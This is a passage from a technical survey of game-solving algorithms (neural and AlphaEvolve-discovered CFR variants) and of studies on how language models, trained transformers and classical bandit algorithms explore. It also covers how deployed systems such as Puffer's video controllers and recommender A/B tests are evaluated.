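Rudolph and colleagues had predicted the outcome, and they acknowledge that their choices could have favoured it in several ways. The search mostly multiplied each algorithm's default settings by random powers of two. For the entropy bonus of the policy-gradient methods, they used the value from an earlier paper on MMD that had already tested it on two of the five games. The other algorithms mostly started from the defaults in their published code, and good settings may exist outside the range of the search. Only one algorithm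 represented each family, although PSRO alone has many later variants. Exploitability still seemed to be falling for all the algorithms after 10 million steps, so a longer run might change their order. Four of the five games involve placing pieces on a three-by-three board.

### What the neural versions lose

The equation linking exploitability to regret still holds when neural networks choose the strategies. But the CFR theorem also requires regret to be small at every information state, and replacing tables with networks removes the reasons to expect that.

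**Exact regrets become noisy estimates.** Tabular CFR computes the regret of every action by going through the whole game. A neural version learns only from the games it plays, so it has to correct for the moves it didn't make. The simplest neural versions do this as EXP3 does, by dividing each result by the probability of the choices that led to it. After ten choices that each had a probability of one third, this multiplies the result by 59,049. The estimates are right on average but vary so much that a network has trouble learning from them. ESCHER avoids the division, but it has to gather its data by playing at random, which seldom reaches the situations that matter between good players.

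A table has a separate entry for each information state, so correcting one doesn't change the others. A neural network shares its weights across states, so adjusting them for one state also changes its behaviour in others. The proof for CFR has no term for the resulting errors.

The theorems for CFR and fictitious play concern the average of all past strategies, which is not easy to compute when a neural network replaces a table. A table can keep a running total, but a network holds only the current strategy. A team therefore has to store old networks and pick one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the average, which introduces new errors.

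Fictitious play and the method behind PSRO assume that a player can find the perfect reply to a given strategy. The neural versions train a new network to find an approximately best reply, so every iteration is a complete reinforcement learning problem. A fixed budget therefore allows few iterations, and a theorem about what happens after very many of them does little to predict the result.

The policy-gradient methods skip most of these steps. MMD, for example, updates its strategy at each decision to the π that maximizes

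average of q(action) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current strategy)

Here q is the estimated value of an action, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ρ is a fixed reference strategy such as choosing at random, and α and η are settings. The first term favors profitable actions, the second keeps the strategy mixed, and the third keeps each change small. PPO has similar parts, though it enforces them differently. With a table instead of a network, MMD performs about as well as CFR, according to the earlier work that introduced it. This suggests that the useful part of the theory may be keeping the strategy mixed and changing it slowly, which works without the averaging that CFR's theorem requires.

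The tabular methods are still much more accurate where they can run. The better CFR variants reduced exploitability to about 0.001 or less on all four board games, while MMD was still at about 0.14 and 0.20 on two of them after 10 million steps. The figures were calculated slightly differently, but the difference is around a hundredfold. The comparison is also uneven, because the tabular solvers knew the rules and examined every position, while MMD learned only from the games it played.

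A frozen policy's exact exploitability guarantees a limit on its average losses, whether it was trained with PPO, CFR or another method. A policy with an exploitability of 0.1 loses at most 0.1 per game on average to any opponent, if it plays each side equally often. In games too large for this calculation, researchers have to look for weaknesses by other means, and some very strong game-playing systems have lost to opponents built specifically to exploit them.

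### CFR variants designed by a language model

Because tabular CFR is only a few lines of update rules, researchers have tried many variations on it by hand. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, automated the search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. The model could change how CFR adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages strategies over time. The score was the exploitability after a fixed number of iterations on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, the bidding game Goofspiel with four cards, and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice.

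Li and colleagues compared the winner, VAD-CFR, with seven existing versions of CFR on 18 games, running each for 1,000 iterations. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 games and was in the top three on the rest. Four of the 18 games had been used in the search, so at least 11 of the 15 wins were on the other 14.

VAD-CFR tracks how much regrets fluctuate, adjusts several settings in response, and increases positive regrets by 10%. To find out which parts were necessary, the researchers removed them one at a time. They measured the effect on a typical game by averaging the middle half of the results on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these averages into the factor by which exploitability changed, so values above 1 mean worse play.

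| Change to VAD-CFR | Four search games | 14 other games |
|---|---|---|
| Stop tracking fluctuations | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Stop exaggerating positive regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Average strategies from the start | 180,000 | 101 |
| Keep only the three essential parts (WOP-CFR) | 6.3 | 0.76 |

Tracking fluctuations made a large difference on the four search games AlphaEvolve had optimized for and almost none elsewhere, so a benchmark score on those four would have made it look essential. The factors in the search-game column are rough because the middle half of four games is only two games.

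The simpler version, WOP-CFR, keeps three ideas. First, it shrinks negative regrets quickly, multiplying them by a factor that falls from one half to about one third over 1,000 iterations, so an action that once looked terrible can return to use soon after it becomes attractive. Second, when choosing a strategy, it counts the latest regret twice, as a prediction of the next one, and raises the results to the power 1.5. If calling and raising had values of 2 and 6 before the power was applied, it would call 16% of the time, compared with 25% under regret matching. Third, it leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average.

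WOP-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games against the same seven rivals. Compared with VAD-CFR, its exploitability was 24% lower on a typical game outside the search but more than six times as high on a typical search game. We would expect this pattern if VAD-CFR's extra parts were overfitted to the four search games. But the researchers chose which parts to keep after seeing how each removal affected results on all 18 games, so the 14 games outside the search were no longer a completely fresh test for WOP-CFR.

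The figure of 500 iterations also seems chosen to fit the test, since it is exactly half of the 1,000 that each algorithm was allowed. WOP-CFR would have no average strategy if it were stopped after 400 iterations, whereas ordinary CFR has one from the first iteration.

A similar search for better versions of PSRO showed a milder version of the same pattern. On a typical game outside the search, the simplified algorithm was about 13% less exploitable than the originally discovered one, but it was about 9% more exploitable on the games used in the search.

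Nobody has proved a regret bound for VAD-CFR or WOP-CFR. Li and colleagues say they provide no formal guarantee of convergence and chose WOP-CFR's combination of parts because it worked in tests. The proof for ordinary CFR doesn't carry over because the new rules change how regrets accumulate. Even ordinary CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in three of the 18 games, because those three have three or four players. One of them was among the four games used in the search.

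The lack of a proof for WOP-CFR matters little in a two-player game small enough for exact calculation. A user can run both WOP-CFR and ordinary CFR, compute the exploitability of each result, and keep the better one. The user has to run two algorithms, but the result is always at least as good as CFR's theorem guarantees. In a larger game, the user can't make this check. The evidence for WOP-CFR is also weaker there, because all 18 test games have fewer than 350,000 information states, less than a tenth of the size of the smallest game in the study by Rudolph and colleagues.

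## Language models as decision-makers

A language model can play a bandit problem without being trained on it. A program writes a prompt that describes the problem and lists past choices and rewards, and the model answers with the name of an arm. The program adds the choice and its reward to the list and prompts the model again. The model's weights don't change during the run, so everything it learns about the arms is in the prompt.

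No regret bound covers a language model acting as the decision-maker. UCB1's bound can be proved because a short formula determines its choices, but nobody has a comparable description of how a language model gets from a prompt to a choice. Evidence about a language model's decisions therefore comes from tests, which are expensive because every round takes at least one query to the model.

### GPT-4 with five arms

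*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five arms. The best arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4.

They wrote 32 versions of the prompt by varying five things:

- whether the arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show;
- whether the prompt hinted that the model should balance exploration and exploitation;
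- whether it listed every past round or gave only each arm's number of plays and average reward;
- whether the model had to name one arm or give a probability for each;
- whether the model reasoned in writing before it answered.

They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable answer.

In more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds each, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt tried the best arm only a handful of times and then never chose it again. In the other runs, it played the best arm almost all the time. This resembles how the greedy algorithm gets stuck, but GPT-4 was not simply following the greedy rule, since in runs of 100 rounds it chose the arm with the highest average reward so far only about half the time.

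### Why the researchers counted suffix failures

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a run a suffix failure if the learner never plays the best arm from some round onwards. They mostly counted runs in which the learner never played it in the second half. A learner that picked among five arms at random would miss the best one for 50 rounds in only about one in 70,000 runs. As with the greedy algorithm's trap, a longer run is unlikely to help a learner that has failed in this way.

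They used this measure because reward was too noisy. GPT-4 was slow and expensive, so most of its settings got only 10 runs of 100 rounds. Over 100 rounds, luck alone gives a run's average reward a standard deviation of about 0.05, a quarter of the difference between always playing the best arm and never playing it. The table shows how misleading reward can be at this scale, with reward rescaled so that 0 means always playing a worse arm and 1 means always playing the best one.

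| Learner, 100 rounds | Median reward | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.47 | 0% |

The basic prompt earned much less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling in the runs of 500 rounds. Its reward looked better than UCB's while UCB was still exploring, because half of the prompt's runs found the best arm early and spent almost no rounds on the others.

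Counting suffix failures does not detect a learner that never settles on any arm, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues also measured how often each learner played its least-used arm. In two settings where GPT-4 was asked for probabilities, it had no suffix failures but kept spreading its choices almost evenly over the arms.

Only one of about 90 combinations of model and settings avoided both problems. It used GPT-4 at temperature 0, with buttons, a hint to explore, summarized history and written reasoning. With so many combinations tested, one might succeed by luck, so the researchers ran it 40 more times, for 200 rounds each. It had suffix failures in 3% of runs and earned about as much as Thompson sampling. When the prompt listed every round instead of a summary, the suffix failure rate rose to 12%.

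The successful prompt relied on a program to count plays and compute averages, which is easy with five arms. With thousands of contexts, each average would cover only a few plays, and somebody would have to design a better summary.

### Early lock-in in 2026

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version of the running example. In each of 50 rounds, a model sent an arithmetic question to one of two peers, one of which answered correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. The prompt showed how often the model had chosen each peer and how well that peer had done. The researchers ran the test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

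All three models tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. UCB tended to choose the better peer. Some mistakes are unavoidable in such a short run, because after 25 questions to each peer the worse one is ahead about one time in five. But a model that picks the same peer nearly 50 times has even less evidence for comparing the two.

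A summary of past results, which helped GPT-4 in 2024, was not enough here, and neither was telling models to balance exploration and exploitation. In a larger test with more realistic tasks, models given that instruction often did worse than choosing peers at random.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on two-armed bandit problems, with 200 runs of 100 rounds in each setting. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, each model at temperature 0 chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After a round without a reward, the models switched arms only 3% to 9% of the time. People given the same problem split their choices about evenly.

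This rigidity does not reduce expected reward when the arms are equally good. When one arm paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%, GPT-4.1 earned 73 and Gemini-2.5 earned 74 at temperature 0, and DeepSeek earned 73 at temperature 1. Always choosing the better arm would earn 75 on average. But the better arm was always the one that the models usually picked first, so a model that never explored would also have scored well. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing.

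### What temperature does

Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a seemingly obvious way to make a model explore, barely changed the pattern. The exception was Gemini-2.5 at a temperature of 2, which switched so often on the unequal arms that its reward fell to 50.

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, found a sharper change with a smaller model, Llama-3.1 8B. They ran it 20 times at each temperature, for 500 rounds per run, on a problem with a gap of 0.2, so the most regret possible in a run was 100.

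| Learner | Suffix failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90% | 90 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 0.7 | 90% | 90 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 85% | 87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 35 |
| Greedy | 47% | 49 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 26 |
| UCB | 1% | 18 |

At ordinary temperatures, the model did much worse than the greedy algorithm. At a temperature of 1.5, it no longer got stuck, but its regret was still twice UCB's. Temperature adds the same kind of randomness throughout a run, whereas a good learner explores less as its evidence grows. A high temperature also makes a model give more invalid answers. Gurjar and colleagues got a regret of 29 by having the model list several different actions and then sampling from the list, gradually concentrating the sampling on fewer actions as the run went on.

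### The names of the arms

Unlike UCB1, a language model responds to the names of the arms. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a problem whose arms paid 75, 50 and 25. One version named the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in the correct order, another swapped the names of the best and worst arms, and a third used random strings. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum, for rewards without noise.

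| Learner | Helpful names | Random strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random strings, Qwen3 and Gemini matched UCB1, but this is weak evidence that they explore well, because without noise a learner only has to try each arm once to find the best one. Over ten rounds, that produces exactly 0.15 of the maximum regret, which is what UCB1 and Gemini scored. The problem GPT-5 got stuck on was harder because its rewards were noisy.

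Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored much more when rewards were negative. Subtracting 100 from every reward does not change which arm is best, and UCB1 would still make the same choices. A team that switches from reporting profits to reporting losses could therefore change how its language model explores.

Language models can write about exploring without exploring much. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they stated the intention had almost no relation to how new or rare their chosen actions were. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar environments, found that agents reused strategies that had worked before, while people tried more varied ones.

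The failure that Krishnamurthy and colleagues described in 2024 persisted in newer models, including GPT-5, although Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well on the easiest version of the problem. The tested models are smaller or older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so the results are only indirect evidence about those.

### Training on regret

One response is to train a model to have low regret. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, first measured the regret of language models without such training. Their main tests were easier than a bandit problem in one respect, because the model saw the loss of every action after each round. In most of these tests, GPT-4's regret seemed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and was sometimes lower than that of standard no-regret learners.

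GPT-4 failed when the losses worked against it. In one test, the model gave a probability for each of two actions, and the action with the higher probability then got a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. If p_t is the higher probability in round t, the model's expected loss in that round is 10 × p_t. The two actions' losses add up to 10 per round, so the better of the two loses at most 5 per round on average. Hence

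regret ≥ Σ 10 × (p_t − ½)

A model that gives one of two actions a 70% probability in every round loses at least 2 per round more than the better action. To have sublinear regret, a learner must move towards equal probabilities, and the tests gave no evidence that GPT-4 did so.

GPT-4's regret also depended on the format of the history. On a sequence that alternated between the actions and then settled on one, GPT-4 did better than the standard no-regret learners when it saw the raw list of losses, and much worse when it saw only the totals. Totals helped in the five-armed bandit, where the order of past rewards doesn't matter, but here they hid the pattern.

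Park and colleagues then proposed a training objective, the regret-loss. For each training step, it draws N sequences of losses, computes the model's regret R_j on each, and minimizes the average of

Σ h(R_j) × f(R_j, k) / Σ f(R_j, k)

Here h is an increasing function, such as the square, and f can be R_j to the power k. When k is 10, a sequence with a regret of 20 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a regret of 10. As N and k grow, the objective approaches the model's worst-case regret. The trainer doesn't need to know the right action in any round.

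In their first theorem, they prove that the trained model's worst-case regret comes close to the lowest that any model of the same architecture can achieve. If the architecture can represent a no-regret learner, the trained model is also one. The theorem requires N and k to go to infinity and training to find the exact minimum of the objective. The remaining error shrinks as √(d/n), where d measures the size of the model and n is the number of training samples, so a large model needs very many samples.

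The second theorem holds for N = 1 but covers only a model with a single, simplified attention layer. Attention is the operation that combines information from different parts of the input in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. If the training losses come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and independent across actions, the best such model is equivalent to follow-the-regularized-leader, a standard learner that favors the actions with the lowest total loss, with a penalty on extreme choices. This learner has a regret bound for every sequence of bounded losses, so training on random losses gives a model whose regret is bounded even when an adversary chooses the losses. The proof assumes that the learner sees the loss of every action, which a bandit player doesn't.

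In experiments, small transformers trained this way did about as well as follow-the-regularized-leader on the two kinds of sequence on which GPT-4 had failed. In randomly generated games between several players, GPT-4 still had lower regret than the trained models.

### Transformers that imitate bandit algorithms

Another approach trains a transformer on records of many bandit problems until it acts like a good learner on new ones. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, randomly sampled five-armed problems and generated a record of plays and rewards for each. They trained the transformer to predict the best arm from the record. It then played new problems by sampling arms from its predicted probabilities.

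A model that predicts perfectly plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the record, which is Thompson sampling. The model explores because its predictions are uncertain at first, although nothing in its training rewards exploration. On 200 new problems of 500 rounds, the model matched UCB and Thompson sampling.

The equivalence holds under three main conditions:

- **The model predicts perfectly.** Its output must equal the true probabilities under the training distribution, which real training only approximates.
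- **The records contain no hidden knowledge.** Each choice in a training record may depend on earlier results but not on which arm is really the best. If experts who knew the answer made the choices, the model would learn that a frequently played arm is probably good, and could then treat its own early choices as evidence.
- **Training covers the problems met in use.** The regret bound includes a factor C, the largest ratio between how common a problem is in use and how common it was in training. If all the problems in use come from a type that made up 1% of the training data, C is about 100. If the type was absent, there is no bound.

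The bound is also on Bayesian regret, not worst-case regret.

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replaced the first condition with an explicit error term. They trained a transformer to copy the choices of another algorithm and proved that the difference between the two in expected total reward is at most of order

T² × √ρ × (√(ln(N × T/δ) / n) + √ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here T is the length of a run, n is the number of training runs, N measures the variety of algorithms that the transformer can represent, and ε is the error of the best copy it can represent. The factor ρ measures how much the copied algorithm's choices differ from those in the training records. It is 1 if the records come from the copied algorithm itself. If they come from random choices between two actions, it can reach about 10^30 over 100 rounds, because the mismatch multiplies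 from round to round.

Lin and colleagues also showed that a transformer with about √T layers can copy a slightly randomized version of LinUCB closely enough to make ε negligible. When the training records come from that algorithm, the regret is LinUCB's own, which grows as √T, plus the copying error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound brings the error term down to the level of LinUCB's regret only when N reaches about T^6.5 × A³ training runs, where A is the number of actions. With 100 rounds and five actions, that is about 10^15 runs. The theorem explains why copying can work, but not how much training data is enough in practice.

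These results cover transformers trained on records of decision problems, not general language models prompted to play a bandit. Lin and colleagues analyse a transformer with a modified attention layer. A transformer that copies a poor algorithm also has that algorithm's regret.

### Letting a classical algorithm choose

A team can also use the language model only to predict each arm's reward and have a bandit algorithm choose arms based on those predictions. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists reward prediction among several ways language models can support bandit algorithms, along with describing contexts and supplying prior knowledge.

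Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) tested a version based on UCB in *When Do We Need LLMs?* They asked Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 several times for each arm's expected reward, then played the arm whose answers had the highest mean plus standard deviation. With 77 arms and ten queries per arm, this takes 770 queries per decision, so they also tried asking about all the arms in one prompt.

The one-prompt version had the lowest regret in simulated film recommendation when the reward depended on text. With rewards based on features extracted from the text, its regret was 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. When the reward was a linear function of numbers, LinUCB was best. Across Berdica and colleagues' tests, ordinary bandit algorithms that used embeddings, lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, matched or beat the language models at a fraction of the cost. They therefore propose a diagnostic,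 based on the geometry of the arms' embeddings, for deciding whether a language model is worth its cost.

UCB1's guarantee doesn't automatically apply when the bonus is computed from the spread of a language model's answers. The guarantee depends on a bonus that almost always covers the error in an arm's average, but the spread of a model's answers has no such link to its error. If a model gives the same wrong prediction for an arm ten times, the arm's bonus is zero, and the algorithm may never play that arm, leaving the error uncorrected.

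Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by not asking the model for predictions. LinUCB chooses which peer to consult, using features such as the peer's past success and how much its answer differs from the model's own, and the language models only answer the questions. Choi and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than √T × ln T if each peer's expected reward is a linear function of the features. That assumption is doubtful in practice, because the peers are language models whose answers change as they interact, and even a small error in the linear model can reduce the learner's reward in every round. Even so, they found that the method improved results on real tasks, and that the gains carried over to benchmarks it hadn't seen.

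When there are few arms and their rewards are stable, an agent that can run code can simply run UCB1 and play whichever arm the program picks. UCB1's regret bound then applies to the agent's choices.

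## How deployed systems are tested and chosen

Most of the tests so far ran on simulated problems, games or converted datasets, where an experimenter can give every learner the same conditions. Conditions with real users and networks never repeat exactly, so a live trial needs far more data to tell two policies apart. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) measured how much more in a year-long trial of video streaming.

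### A trial with 63,508 viewers

Puffer, a free website, streamed six television channels live. Between January 2019 and February 2020, it delivered 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users. The server split the video into chunks of about two seconds and held ten versions of each, from small and blurred to large and sharp. A controller chose which version to send next. Chunks that are too large for the connection empty the viewer's buffer, which holds up to 15 seconds of video, and freeze the picture, while chunks that are too small make the picture look worse than it needs to.

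Puffer assigned each session to a controller at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main experiment compared five controllers over about eight months. BBA, the simplest, limits the size of the next chunk according to how full the buffer is. MPC-HM predicts the connection's speed from the last five chunks and plans a few chunks ahead. RobustMPC-HM does the same but plans for a slower connection than it predicts. Pensieve is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator to choose chunks. Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, plans like MPC-HM but gets its predictions from a neural network that learns from Puffer's data.

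| Controller | Time frozen | Picture quality (dB) | Average time on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 33.6 min |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 30.8 min |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 31.6 min |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 31.0 min |

Earlier studies had often used BBA as the baseline that newer controllers beat. On Puffer, MPC-HM had slightly better picture quality than BBA but froze more, while Pensieve and RobustMPC-HM froze less but had worse picture quality. Only Fugu did better than BBA on both measures. Its viewers also stayed 5% to 9% longer, but the increase came entirely from sessions of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues couldn't fully explain it.

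### Why the margins of error stayed wide

Only 4% of the 637,189 streams froze. Viewing times were very uneven, and slow connections made up 14% of viewing time but 83% of freezing. A controller's score therefore depends heavily on a small number of bad streams, which it gets by chance. Averages from heavy-tailed distributions like this one settle slowly.

Even with at least two and a half years of video per controller, the 95% confidence intervals for time spent frozen ranged from ±13% to ±21% of the estimate. If two controllers each have an interval of ±17%, the difference between them is uncertain by about 24%. Video spent about 11% less time frozen with Pensieve than with BBA, which could easily be chance. Fugu's reduction relative to BBA was about 32%, too large to attribute to chance even with the widest intervals.

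Earlier papers reported improvements of 3% to 25%, based on recorded traces or live tests lasting hours or days. According to Yan and colleagues, even a year of video per controller isn't enough to distinguish a 20% reduction in freezing from chance. They also estimate that about two years of video are enough to distinguish controllers whose true performance differs by 15%, which seems optimistic given their own confidence intervals.

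Puffer collected about 60 days of video per day, so it needed all its traffic for 12 days to gather two years of video. Yan and colleagues understood that YouTube had more than 60 million streams running at any time, enough to supply two years of video in about a second. For a company of that size, chance is probably a smaller problem than errors in how it runs the trial. But even with 30 million streams, a Facebook trial of a controller similar to Pensieve found no change in freezing beyond the statistical noise.

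### What the simulators left out

To find out why the ranking had changed, Yan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of test Pensieve's developers had used. Automated viewers played a ten-minute clip over artificial connections whose speed followed recordings of American home broadband. Video froze the least under Pensieve in this test. A version of Fugu trained in the same set-up performed far worse on the live site than every other controller.

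One cause was that the recorded connections differed from those of Puffer's viewers. When Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on recordings from Puffer, it improved but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

A likely reason is that a recording shows only the speed of a past download. On a real network, speed depends partly on chunk size, so a different choice would have produced a different speed. As in the bandit problem, feedback on the other choices is missing. Reinforcement learning requires information about the consequences of those choices, and replaying the recording gives incorrect information.

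Fugu's network has the easier task of predicting how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and the correct answer is available seconds later. An ordinary planning program then makes the choice. The network gives a probability for each possible arrival time. A version that predicted a single time froze five times as much, and a version that used a linear model instead of a neural network froze two and a half times as much.

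The trial was not entirely fair to Pensieve, which aims for a high data rate, while the other four controllers had a measure of picture quality for every version of a chunk. All the video came from one university server, so the results may not carry over to a commercial service. Regret bounds played no part in choosing between the controllers. A year of good results can't rule out a collapse on some unfamiliar network, so other researchers deliberately search for such failures.

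### When two learners share their data

Yan and colleagues trained Fugu's network on data from all the controllers on the site. The trial therefore measured how Fugu performs alongside the others, not how it would perform if it served everyone and trained only on the results of its own choices. For some learners, these two settings give opposite results.

Websites usually compare two systems with an A/B test, which assigns each user to one of them at random and compares the average results. If both systems learn during the test, they often learn from the same data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when such a test picks the wrong system.

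Their example is a website that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. Two customers arrive in each round. Greedy makes a recommendation to one and UCB to the other, and both see all past ratings. Suppose there are two companies, which satisfy 60% and 50% of their customers, and greedy starts with the unlucky results that trap it in the running example. UCB keeps sending customers to both companies, so the better company's average rating recovers and greedy switches to it.

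From then on, greedy almost always recommends the better company, while UCB still sends some customers to the worse one to check. Greedy benefits from this exploration, but only UCB's customers get the worse recommendations it requires. The table gives rough estimates for a test with 10,000 customers per learner, using Han and colleagues' formula for UCB1.

| Learner | Regret in the shared test, 10,000 customers each | Regret if it served all 20,000 customers alone |
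|---|---|---|
| Greedy | less than 10 | at least 580 |
| UCB1 | about 110 | about 113 |

Greedy looks more than ten times better than UCB1 in the test, but it would lose at least five times as much if the website adopted it. The test also makes UCB1 look worse than it is, because UCB1 bears the losses from exploration that benefits twice as many customers.

Li and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When greedy runs alongside UCB, its regret stays below a constant instead of growing linearly. The same holds alongside any learner that is almost certain to play the best arm at least 4 ln T / gap² times in T rounds. This condition is mild, since a learner with sublinear regret plays the best arm in almost every round.

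The test does pick the better learner if the other one is worse because it explores too much. Li and colleagues showed this for versions of UCB and epsilon-greedy that explore to different degrees. A learner that explores too much keeps doing so whatever data it receives, so sharing data doesn't hide its losses.

### Detecting and reducing the bias

Companies usually increase a new system's share of traffic in steps, and Li and colleagues use these steps as a check. If the average result over all users gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, the winner may depend on the other learner's exploration. In their simulation, greedy looked better than UCB at every share of traffic. Total regret rose steeply only when greedy had about 96% of the traffic, so a company that stopped checking at 90% would have missed the problem.

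The check relies on a simple model in which all users have the same preferences. Li and colleagues also suspect that no test design picks the right winner for every pair of learners that share data.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that data sharing matters in practice. Brennan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, analysed a test on a recommender system with millions of users. The system showed more newly published content in a quarter of countries. Users in the other countries also began to watch more new content, and the increase was larger in countries whose viewing habits overlapped more with those of the first group. The shared system had apparently learned from the first group which new items were good. This is a correlation between countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge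 that it is not fully rigorous evidence.

In a simulation of 100 users choosing among 1,000 items, an ordinary test exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten in the most severe cases. Each of the three remedies compared reduced the bias but had a drawback.

- Each learner can train only on its own users' data. Both then learn from less data than they would in full use, which may harm one more than the other.
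- The experimenter can split the items as well as the users. This reduced the bias most in their main simulation, but each learner also has fewer items to recommend.
- The experimenter can assign whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one learner. This reduced the bias least and made the estimates less precise, but it didn't starve either learner of data.

Keeping the data apart is also expensive for a company that runs many tests at once, because it may have to train and store separate neural networks for each arm.

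### Thompson sampling before its proof

*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) suggested that the method was unpopular because it lacked theory. Existing proofs showed only that it eventually finds the best arm, and put no limit on the losses along the way. Chapelle and Li, then at Yahoo, compared it with other methods on advertising and news.

The advertising test used real visits and 66,373 real advertisements, but simulated the clicks. The table gives each method's regret in click-through rate at the best setting tried.

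| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.72% |
| LinUCB | 4.14% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.98% |
| Greedy | 5.00% |
| Random choice | 31.95% |

Even without tuning, Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.81%, lower than that of any other method. The greedy method also did well, perhaps because the varied contexts made it try different advertisements.

Thompson sampling's advantage over UCB grew when feedback was delayed. Chapelle and Li simulated a choice among ten articles, some of which were retired and replaced over time, and varied how often the learners received results. Over a million rounds, UCB had a regret of about 24,000 and Thompson sampling about 9,000 when results arrived after every round. When results arrived only every 1,000 rounds, the figures were about 226,000 and 59,000. UCB makes the same choice until new results arrive, so one poor choice can fill a whole batch,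 while Thompson sampling spreads its choices by drawing at random.

The news experiment used 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page in which the site had shown a random article. It replayed these visits to each learner and counted only those in which the learner picked the article the visitor had seen. With about 20 articles to choose from, this leaves roughly one visit in 20, or 1.7 million, but the estimate is unbiased even for a learner that changes as it goes. Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other methods when results arrived an hour late.

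Chapelle and Li recommended Thompson sampling because it performed well, tolerated delayed feedback and was simple. They asked for a regret bound because it might make the method as popular as its rivals and might show how far users could safely reduce exploration. In their simulations, reducing exploration often lowered average regret but caused very large losses in some runs, a pattern that Fan and Glynn later explained.

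Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2012) that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The theorem covers bandit problems without contexts. Yahoo's advertising model, which had performed well, used contexts, approximate beliefs and hourly updates, so the proof removed an objection to the method but did not cover that model.

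### Randomization as a requirement

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) mentions that by 2016 Google Analytics supported Thompson sampling in its tests of web pages. The paper's own system, Microsoft's Decision Service, emphasized a different requirement, that every choice include some randomness. It recorded the context, the action, the reward and the probability of the action.

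With such records, a company can use inverse propensity scoring to estimate how other policies would have performed, which the logs of a purely greedy policy don't allow. An ordinary A/B test needs a new group of users for every policy it tests. With the logs, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, and Agarwal and colleagues say that testing a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests. The precision of the estimates also depends on the lowest probability that the system gives any action.

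Microsoft's news site, MSN, used the service to choose stories for its home page. The software included Cover, an algorithm whose worst-case regret grows at the best possible rate. MSN instead ran the default, epsilon-greedy with ε at 33%. Its regret grows linearly, but it shows every article with a known probability that is not too small. With 20 articles, that probability is at least 1.65%. Lowering ε to 5% would reduce the minimum to 0.25%, and equally precise estimates would then take 6.6 times as many visits. The random choices did less harm at MSN than they would at some sites, because editors had already picked the articles.

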